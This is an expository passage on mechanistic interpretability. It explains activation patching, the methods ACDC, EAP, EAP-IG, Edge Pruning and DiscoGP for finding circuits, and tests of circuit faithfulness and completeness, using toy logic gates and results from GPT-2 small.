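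The gates are still a useful approximation. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit by which direction of patching found them, and compared the result with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. For instance, a name mover needed input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. This is roughly what we would expect if each step of a procedure is necessary but several components can carry out the same step.

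### Why a sufficient component doesn't do the task alone

A component can be called "sufficient" even if it cannot do the task by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

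Noising shows that the model needs every part of this circuit: the encodings of both words, the head and the neuron. When a researcher denoises one component at a time, only the neuron restores the answer. But the model computed the neuron's clean activation from a clean "Nobel" and a clean "Peace", so copying that activation into the corrupted run also brings in the result of the earlier steps. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer would always restore the answer, but it would give no information about how the model computed it.

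Heimersheim and Nanda therefore conclude that successful denoising identifies a *cross-section* of the circuit, a set of points that together carry all the information the rest of the model needs. The same holds for connections. In the example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. If the researcher instead corrupts every connection outside the circuit, the answer survives only if those two and the connection from the head to the neuron all stay clean.

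GPT-2 small shows the same pattern on the indirect-object task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names and ranked all 144 heads by NIE and by PIE. All nine of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads were in the top 26 by NIE, but only one was by PIE, in 19th place. This is probably because these heads signal that a name has been repeated, and that signal can't raise the score of "Mary" in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, where there is no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Name mover 9.9 acts at the end of the process, and its clean output already favours "Mary". It had the highest PIE, at 2.58, but an NIE of only 0.29, since the model can largely do without it when everything else is intact.

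How much the two directions disagree depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the NIE and PIE rankings of heads using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

| Model | Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
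| GPT-2 small | indirect object, names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | indirect object, three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | indirect object, three unrelated names | 0.15 |

When a corrupted prompt changes only one thing, fewer components need to be restored together, and the model's response to such a small change is closer to additive, as in an ADDER gate. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend these narrow changes for exploratory work because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. The difference between the two measures is called the interaction effect.

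### Three meanings of "necessary"

Suppose noising a head makes the model give the wrong name. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the head was necessary in this run, that it is necessary across a set of prompts, or that it is necessary for any way of doing the task.

The claim about one run is the closest to Lewis's definition, which covers particular events, not generalisations. It means that the head was necessary given this prompt, this replacement value and everything else as it was. When two inputs to an OR gate are both active, neither is necessary in this sense, even though either would have been enough by itself.

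Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that patching experiments usually don't establish even this claim. The experiments typically show that an intervention changes the output on average, whereas necessity concerns what would have happened on a specific input. They say that establishing necessity requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed when the component changes. They see the testing in both directions that Heimersheim and Nanda advise as a practical step towards this.

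The requirement seems easy to meet for a component in the network's own graph. The graph is a structural model of the network, and the same input with the same patch always gives the same output, so noising a head on one prompt shows whether the head was necessary there. The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept that the activation supposedly represents, such as honesty, because the graph has no node for honesty and replacing the activation may change other things too.

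A claim about a set of prompts is ambiguous unless the researcher says whether it applies to every prompt or only to the average. An average noising effect of 0.5 could mean an effect of 0.5 on every prompt, or an effect of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. An average of zero could come from a head that helps on some prompts and does equal harm on others. Lewis noticed a similar ambiguity in everyday generalisations such as "C-events cause E-events", which can mean that some C causes some E, that every E has some C as a cause, or that every C causes some E. "This head produces the right name" could mean that it sometimes does, or that the model never gets the name right without it.

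Ablation can settle the stronger reading for a fixed list of prompts if the researcher tests each prompt and reports each result. For a larger population, such as all indirect-object sentences, the researcher can use a random sample to estimate how often the head is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results don't support conclusions about prompts outside the tested distribution.

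Ablating a component in a single model shows what happens when that model, with its current weights, loses the component. It can't establish that every way of doing the task needs the component, because another model might do the task differently, as the three billion-parameter models mentioned earlier do with indirect objects. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate claim, which requires ruling out other pathways. Ablation can show that the task doesn't require the component, though, if the model still does the task reliably after a researcher has removed the component's information.

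Even a single model can change which components it relies on. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and used patching to measure the effect of each connection during training. The important components changed substantially, including on a gender task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time before fine-tuning. The shift also occurred when the model started at 100% accuracy, so it was not just a result of learning a new ability. Attention components changed much more than MLP blocks.

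These results matter for a common way of modifying models, in which engineers identify the components responsible for a skill and train only those, freezing the rest. Ablation may correctly identify the components the model needs before training, but freezing the others can prevent training from moving the skill to components that would work better.

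## How search algorithms build a circuit from ablation effects

Measuring the effect of one edge takes one patched run. Finding a circuit means choosing a whole set of edges, and the 32,000 or so edges of GPT-2 small allow about $2^{32{,}000}$ sets, far too many to test. Researchers therefore use algorithms that search for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour when every other edge carries corrupted activations. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the goal as

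$$\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\big[\,D\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\,\big] \quad \text{with} \quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c$$

Here $G$ is the full set of edges, $C$ is the circuit, and $c$ is the share of edges that the circuit must leave out. $p_G$ is the full model's prediction on the clean prompt $x$, and $p_C$ is its prediction when the edges outside $C$ carry their activations from the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$. $D$ is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

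The main algorithms differ most clearly in how they handle redundancy, so it helps to run each of them on the two-input OR gate introduced earlier, a capped sum:

$$f = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

As before, both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

### Greedy pruning

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes edges one at a time:

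1. Start with the whole graph as the current circuit $H$, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back towards the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace the edge's activation with its corrupted value and run the model.
4. Delete the edge for good if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \text{ without the edge}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$
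Otherwise put it back.

Because of the second term, the test measures how much extra damage a deletion does after all the earlier ones. An edge that was dispensable in the intact model can become essential once ACDC has deleted its substitute. Small amounts of damage can also add up, since each of thousands of deletions may add almost $\tau$.

Suppose ACDC tests $x_1$ first on the OR gate. Corrupting it leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so ACDC deletes it. Corrupting $x_2$ now lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If it had tested $x_2$ first, it would have kept $x_1$ instead. The finished circuit works, but which input it contains depends on the order of the tests, and the circuit doesn't show that the gate had a second input.

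Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC kept only one of the heads. The order of testing also mattered in a trained model. They normally tested higher-numbered heads first, but they got better circuits by testing lower-numbered heads first in a two-layer model that continues repeated phrases.

ACDC can be very precise. When GPT-2 small's task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It does less well with components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object task, which it recovered only at very small thresholds. Replacing the KL divergence with the logit difference made the search less stable. In one run of an early version that tried to maximise the logit difference,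 the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during pruning, compared with about 3.55 for the full model.

### Gradient scores at the clean point

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge, which becomes expensive in larger models. CodeLlama-13B, for example, has 3.88 million edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed estimating all the effects at once. (They describe ACDC's cost as exponential in the number of components. In fact it tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.)

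Their method, *edge attribution patching* or EAP, uses gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every activation. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $L$ is a loss such as the negative logit difference, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The score multiplies the size of the change by the slope at the starting point. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign so that edges that lower the right answer can also be in the circuit.

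The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same from the clean value to the corrupted one. In the four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated fairly weakly with real patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. EAP still matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough score can be good enough to separate important edges from the thousands that do almost nothing. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

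EAP drops both inputs of the OR gate. The clean inputs add up to 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either input leaves the output at 1. The slope is therefore zero, and both inputs score $(0-1)\times 0 = 0$. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older gradient method, HISP, to use essentially the same formula, and it also found neither head in their toy transformer.

Noising the inputs one at a time would also miss them, but EAP can miss components that noising would find. In the partly redundant gate $\min(1,\,0.7x_1+0.7x_2)$, noising one input has an effect of 0.3. EAP gives both inputs a score of zero because the clean sum of 1.4 is above the cap, where the slope is zero.

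For the same reason, EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its loss. The divergence is at its minimum of zero on an unpatched clean run, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the zero-slope problem with *integrated gradients*, an existing technique for measuring the importance of input words. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts:

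$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors that encode their tokens before the first layer. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$ steps, so the method takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. The KL divergence also becomes usable, because it generally has a nonzero gradient at the blended prompts.

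For the OR gate, suppose that both inputs rise in proportion to the blend, so that $x_1 = x_2 = k/5$:

| Step $k$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | Output | Slope for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.4, so the estimated change in the output is −0.4 for each input, and EAP-IG finds both. With many small steps, each score approaches −0.5, so their sum approaches −1, the effect of corrupting both inputs together.

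This works because blending the prompts moves both inputs at once. If only $x_1$ moved while $x_2$ stayed clean, the sum would never fall below 1, and the slope would be zero along the whole path. EAP-IG therefore gives each edge a share of a joint effect, beyond improving EAP's estimate of a single-edge effect. An AND gate and an averaging ADDER gate would also give −0.5 per input in the limit, so the scores can be used to find the inputs of all three gates but not to determine which gate they belong to. In a real model the split is less tidy, because activations don't follow a straight line as the embeddings change, and a blended embedding usually doesn't correspond to an actual word.

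Hanna and colleagues' results on six tasks in GPT-2 small fit this account fairly well. EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's on every task, although its estimates were not consistently closer to the real patching effects. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, while the other methods scored it highly.

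On a task that asks for a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with the KL divergence matched the full model using 2,000 edges. No circuit chosen from real single-edge patching scores did as well. EAP-IG may have done better by crediting redundant edges, but Hanna and colleagues suggest that its circuit may instead have left out heads that make the right answer less likely. On the indirect-object task, circuits from real patching soon recovered more than 80% of the logit difference, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

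### Learned masks

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, treats the search as a training problem. Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ receives the mixture

$$\sum_{j}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A value of 1 keeps the edge, and 0 ablates it. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a target size. At the end, the researcher rounds every value to 0 or 1.

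To apply this to the OR gate, let the error be 1 minus the output, and charge 0.1 for each edge kept:

| Inputs kept | Error | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| one | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best choice is to keep one input. The two inputs are equally good, so the mask's starting values and the randomness in training determine which one is kept.

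The mask must also be nearly binary during training. If each input had a fixed mask value of 0.5, the two halves would add up to 1 and the total would again be 0.1, but rounding might then keep both inputs or neither. Edge Pruning avoids this by drawing the values at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. If each input is fully on half the time, independently of the other, both are off in a quarter of the draws. This raises the average total to 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so training moves away from this arrangement.

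DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced, can learn masks for the model's individual weights as well as its edges, and sets whatever it removes to zero. It uses exact 0 or 1 values when running the model, and passes gradients through an underlying continuous score. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

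The first part rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and the last penalises its size. The middle part adds a penalty if the rest of the model can still do the task better than chance. This could change the result on the OR gate, because if the circuit keeps only $x_1$, the rest of the model still contains $x_2$ and still outputs 1. When this penalty is larger than the size penalty for another edge, the best solution is to keep both inputs.

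Mask methods need a forward and a backward pass at every training step. Edge Pruning also uses more memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running total. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on CodeLlama-13B by spreading the work over several processors. The resulting circuits kept 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model's performance on evaluating true-or-false expressions.

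### The comparison on toy gates

| Method | Cost | OR inputs kept | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge | one | order of the tests |
| EAP | two forward passes, one backward | neither | zero slope at the clean point |
| EAP-IG, five steps | about six forward passes, five backward | both, if the cutoff is low enough | the path average |
| Edge Pruning | one forward and one backward pass per training step | one | starting values of the mask |
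| DiscoGP | one forward and one backward pass per training step | one or both | weight of the completeness term |

Chen and colleagues compared greedy search, linear estimation and learned masks in this way, and checked the results by running ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on toy transformers. Their findings match the calculations above. With noising, all three methods found every input to the AND and ADDER gates. On the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one input and EAP found neither. With denoising, the results for the AND and OR gates swapped.

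Their comparison doesn't cover every method in each family. The row for linear estimation describes EAP, but averaging along a path changes the result. In the row for masks, they rate both Edge Pruning and DiscoGP as incomplete under noising. That rating follows from a loss that contains only accuracy and size, whereas DiscoGP's loss has a completeness term.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to combine noising and denoising in each method. For EAP, this means adding the gradient at the corrupted point, where the slope of the OR gate is 1. They tested this on GPT-2 small by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, using both directions instead of noising alone reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. We would expect this if the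 order of tests and the starting values often determine which interchangeable edges are kept. EAP with noising alone has little of this randomness because it tends to leave out all of the interchangeable edges.

### Which method works best

Recent papers differ on which search method performs best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a 2025 benchmark, and that other gradient methods remain competitive. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, conclude that methods that optimise a mask tend to outperform heuristic ones, and name DiscoGP as the method with the best reported performance. Researchers are also using mask methods beyond text. For example, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to models that process sound.

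Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of ablation. Yu and colleagues tested indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small by setting everything outside them to zero. A DiscoGP circuit with 2.97% of the edges chose the right name every time, while an ACDC circuit with 2.45% was right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. This shows that ACDC's circuit doesn't work under zero ablation, but ACDC had optimised it using corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues found the same mismatch between search and evaluation in the earlier tests on compiled transformers.

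Yu and colleagues defend zeroing as the stricter test, because corrupted activations can still carry information about the task. As evidence, they cite an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the clean and corrupted activations on an edge in this task, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But this is weak evidence that the corrupted activations carry information about the answer. The two prompts share nearly all their words, so their activations should be very similar even if the small remaining difference contains everything that distinguishes one name from the other.

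### When two scoring methods disagree

Gradient methods can also disagree with each other under the same ablation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the components that contributed to it. This backward pass treats quantities such as the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, which removes much of the noise in the gradients of deep networks.

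RelP takes the same amount of compute as EAP and can be far more accurate. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, its scores correlated at 0.956 with real patching effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. It doesn't solve the OR problem, though. Its rule for activation functions gives the ordinary gradient for ReLU, so both inputs to the toy gate would still score zero.

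*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. For each task, it selected the top 10% of components by score on each of 1,000 prompts, then built the circuit from components selected on at least half of the prompts. It measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 37% of their components. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the overlap was 0.16.

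An overlap of 0.23 is above chance, since two random tenths of a model's components would overlap by about 0.05. But EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The scores themselves were also only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same prompt, so the cutoff isn't the only cause of the low overlap.

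The two methods also tended to select different kinds of component. EAP-IG selected more components from early layers, and its circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these blocks among its 234 components, so circuits made mainly of MLP blocks will overlap heavily whatever the task, which probably accounts for some of the 0.56 overlap.

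Redundancy may explain part of the disagreement, since EAP-IG gives each redundant component a share of the joint effect, while RelP uses a coefficient from the clean prompt alone. Estimation error may also explain some of it. Researchers could measure how much by patching the disputed components directly. The five models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each, so testing every one in a model takes at most 1,188 patched runs per prompt. These runs would show which method better estimates the effect of ablating a single component, but patching one component at a time would still show zero effect for each input to an OR gate.

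## Tests for a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness, minimality and specificity

A search algorithm returns a set of components or edges, but researchers still have to check whether that set is the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, and most later tests are variations on them. All three use the average logit difference over many indirect-object sentences. This average is $F(M)$ for the full model $M$ and $F(C)$ for a circuit $C$ run with everything outside it ablated. Removing a set of components $K$ from each gives $F(M \setminus K)$ and $F(C \setminus K)$.

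| Criterion | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ is small | circuits that lack something the behaviour needs |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$ is small for *every* $K \subseteq C$ | circuits that leave out parts the model can fall back on |
| Minimality | for every member $v$, $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\rvert$ is large for *some* $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ | circuits with members that never make a difference |

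Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which $K$ is empty, so a complete circuit is always faithful. The reverse doesn't hold.

### Two identical parts in parallel

Wang and colleagues use a model with two identical, separate parts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, to explain why all three criteria are needed. Each part can do the task alone, and an OR operation combines their results. Let the score be 1 if at least one part works and 0 otherwise.

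Suppose a researcher finds only $C_1$. It scores 1, as the full model does, so it is perfectly faithful. If we then remove $K = C_1$ from both, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 1. The difference of 1 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

The circuit containing both parts is complete, but it would fail a minimality test that removed only one component at a time. Every component would look unnecessary, because the other part would still work. The definition therefore lets the researcher remove a set $K$ first. To show that a component $v$ of $C_1$ belongs in the circuit, the researcher can choose $K = C_2$. The remaining circuit scores 1 with $v$ and 0 without it, since each step in $C_1$ depends on the one before.

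### How the indirect-object circuit did

The published circuit in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, out of a full logit difference of 3.56, though as described earlier, this score depends heavily on the type of ablation. The circuit also passed the minimality test. For most heads, Wang and colleagues could use the head's own class as $K$, while others needed a more careful choice. With these choices, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04, though they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

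Completeness is harder to test, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing $K$. Removing any of ten random subsets, or a whole class of heads such as the name movers, left only small differences between the circuit and the model. But when they built $K$ one component at a time, always trying to increase the difference, they found sets for which it reached 3.09. That is nearly the difference between a working model and one that can't tell the two names apart. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so they didn't show what the circuit was missing.

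Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller, "naive" circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and with only two duplicate-token and two induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did, possibly because leaving out heads that lower the right answer's score offsets the loss of heads that raise it. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that this circuit was incomplete, since the model kept working after removals that broke the circuit. The step-by-step search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

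So faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation. The easier completeness tests support the full circuit over the naive one, but the full circuit doesn't meet the stated definition of completeness.

### Removing the whole circuit is a weaker test

Because there are too many subsets to check, many researchers use a shortcut: they ablate only the circuit and measure how much the model's output changes. Chen and colleagues write this change as $D(G \setminus C \,\|\, G)$, where $G$ is the full graph, $C$ is the circuit, and $D$ measures the difference in output. The larger the change, the more complete they consider the circuit. Yu and colleagues, who developed DiscoGP, use the same approach.

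This checks roughly one of the subsets in the original definition, $K = C$. If the circuit really is complete, the model without it should do no better than a fully ablated model. But a circuit can pass this check, and be faithful too, while still missing a backup. Consider a model with three components and the output

$$f = c \cdot \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable, and both need $c$. Suppose the proposed circuit is $\{a, c\}$:

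| Components removed | Circuit's output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ (the whole circuit) | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row reveals that $b$ is missing. Removing the whole circuit also removes $c$, so $b$ has nothing to work with.

The indirect-object circuit has a similar structure. The name movers correspond to $a$, the backup name movers to $b$ and the S-inhibition heads to $c$, since both kinds of name mover receive input from S-inhibition heads. Removing only the name movers reveals that the naive circuit lacks the backups. Removing the whole naive circuit could easily fail to reveal this, because it would also remove the S-inhibition heads.

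### The smallest faithful and the smallest complete circuit

Chen and colleagues used the shortcut definition to show that searching for faithfulness and searching for completeness lead to different circuits. Their result follows from the three gates introduced earlier. Here, each gate has two inputs and a full output of 1, and the ADDER averages its inputs.

| Gate | Inputs in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output after removing the circuit |
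|---|---|---|---|
| AND | one | 0 | 0 |
| AND | both | 1 | 0 |
| OR | one | 1 | 1 |
| OR | both | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ADDER | both | 1 | 0 |

For faithfulness, the circuit must output 1 on its own, so it must include both inputs to an AND or ADDER gate but needs only one input to an OR gate. For completeness in the shortcut sense, removing the circuit must make the output fall to 0, so it must include both inputs to an OR or ADDER gate but needs only one input to an AND gate.

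Now suppose a model adds the outputs of an AND gate and an OR gate:

$$f = A_1 A_2 + \min(1,\; A_3 + A_4)$$

The full output is 2. A smallest faithful circuit is $\{A_1, A_2, A_3\}$, but removing it leaves $A_4$, so the output is still 1. A smallest complete circuit is $\{A_1, A_3, A_4\}$, but it outputs only 1 by itself. The only circuit that passes both tests contains all four inputs. An algorithm that looks for the smallest faithful circuit therefore leaves out one input to the OR gate, as ACDC and Edge Pruning did in the toy examples.

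This result depends on the shortcut. Under the original definition, $K$ can be empty, so a complete circuit must also be faithful, which requires both inputs to the AND gate. The derivation also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. If we count edges, including the two that carry the gates' results to the final sum, cutting just those two reduces the output to zero, so they would pass the removal test without identifying any of the earlier steps.

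In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by both noising and denoising. Across three tasks and sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the circuits found by both methods did more damage. When run alone, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage for the more complete circuits.

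### Statistical tests on six published circuits

None of these criteria specifies how small a gap has to be, and there is still no agreed standard: Barez and colleagues proposed a unified framework for evaluating such claims as recently as 2026. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests with a pass or fail result. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

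- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the model should outscore each other about equally often. In practice, the circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- *Independence.* After removal of the circuit, the rest of the model should have no information about the task. Its score on a prompt should then be statistically independent of the full model's score on that prompt.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong there. To get such edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect isn't reliably larger than 90% of these.

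| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | compiled from a program | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion of x's | compiled from a program | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated phrases | small trained transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | small trained transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
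| Later year | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits in compiled models, whose workings are known in advance, passed everything. Neither circuit from GPT-2 small passed any of the three.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The minimality test removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, without first removing a set $K$. A circuit that includes both inputs to an OR gate, as completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense requires, can therefore fail this test because each input looks unnecessary when removed alone. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did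 not measure how often it would miss one.

They also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. The later-year circuit was just as faithful after losing about half its edges, and the indirect-object circuit could lose about 20%. Some of the removed edges could be spare inputs to OR gates, but the published circuits were larger than they needed to be to reproduce the model's behaviour.

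These circuits fail the strict tests, but they are far from arbitrary. Two less strict tests compared each circuit with random ones. The GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, probably because a random selection of that size tends to miss something essential. Removing any of the four circuits in trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of edges elsewhere in the model.

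Surprisingly, when the removal tests used activations from corrupted prompts, ablating *every* edge in GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the circuit. Replacing everything gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage after removal isn't enough to judge a circuit by, which is another problem for the shortcut.

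### Comparing search methods across circuit sizes

A single faithfulness score depends on how many edges the researcher decides to keep. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore scored each search method over a range of circuit sizes. They define faithfulness as a ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

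$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the model. If leaving out the negative name movers raised $f$ to 1.3, this would count as an improvement under CPR and an error under CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does.

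These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |

EAP-IG did best on average. Patching every edge gives exact single-edge effects, but it did badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, and that single-edge effects may poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

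The scores are less informative about small circuits than they seem. Mueller and colleagues measured circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joined the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits failed completely at 50% and below would score 0.75, almost exactly the score for random edges. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 5% and were perfect from 10% onwards would score about 0.075. That is close to the best scores on some tasks, although researchers usually want circuits well below 5%.

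*MIB* also doesn't test completeness. A method that keeps one input to an OR gate reaches full faithfulness with fewer edges than a method that keeps both, so it gets a better score.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for another reason. A method that correctly identifies components with strong negative effects will include them early, which lowers $f$ and worsens the score. This is a fair criticism if CMD is used to test whether a method ranks components correctly, but less so if the aim is for the circuit at each size to behave like the model.

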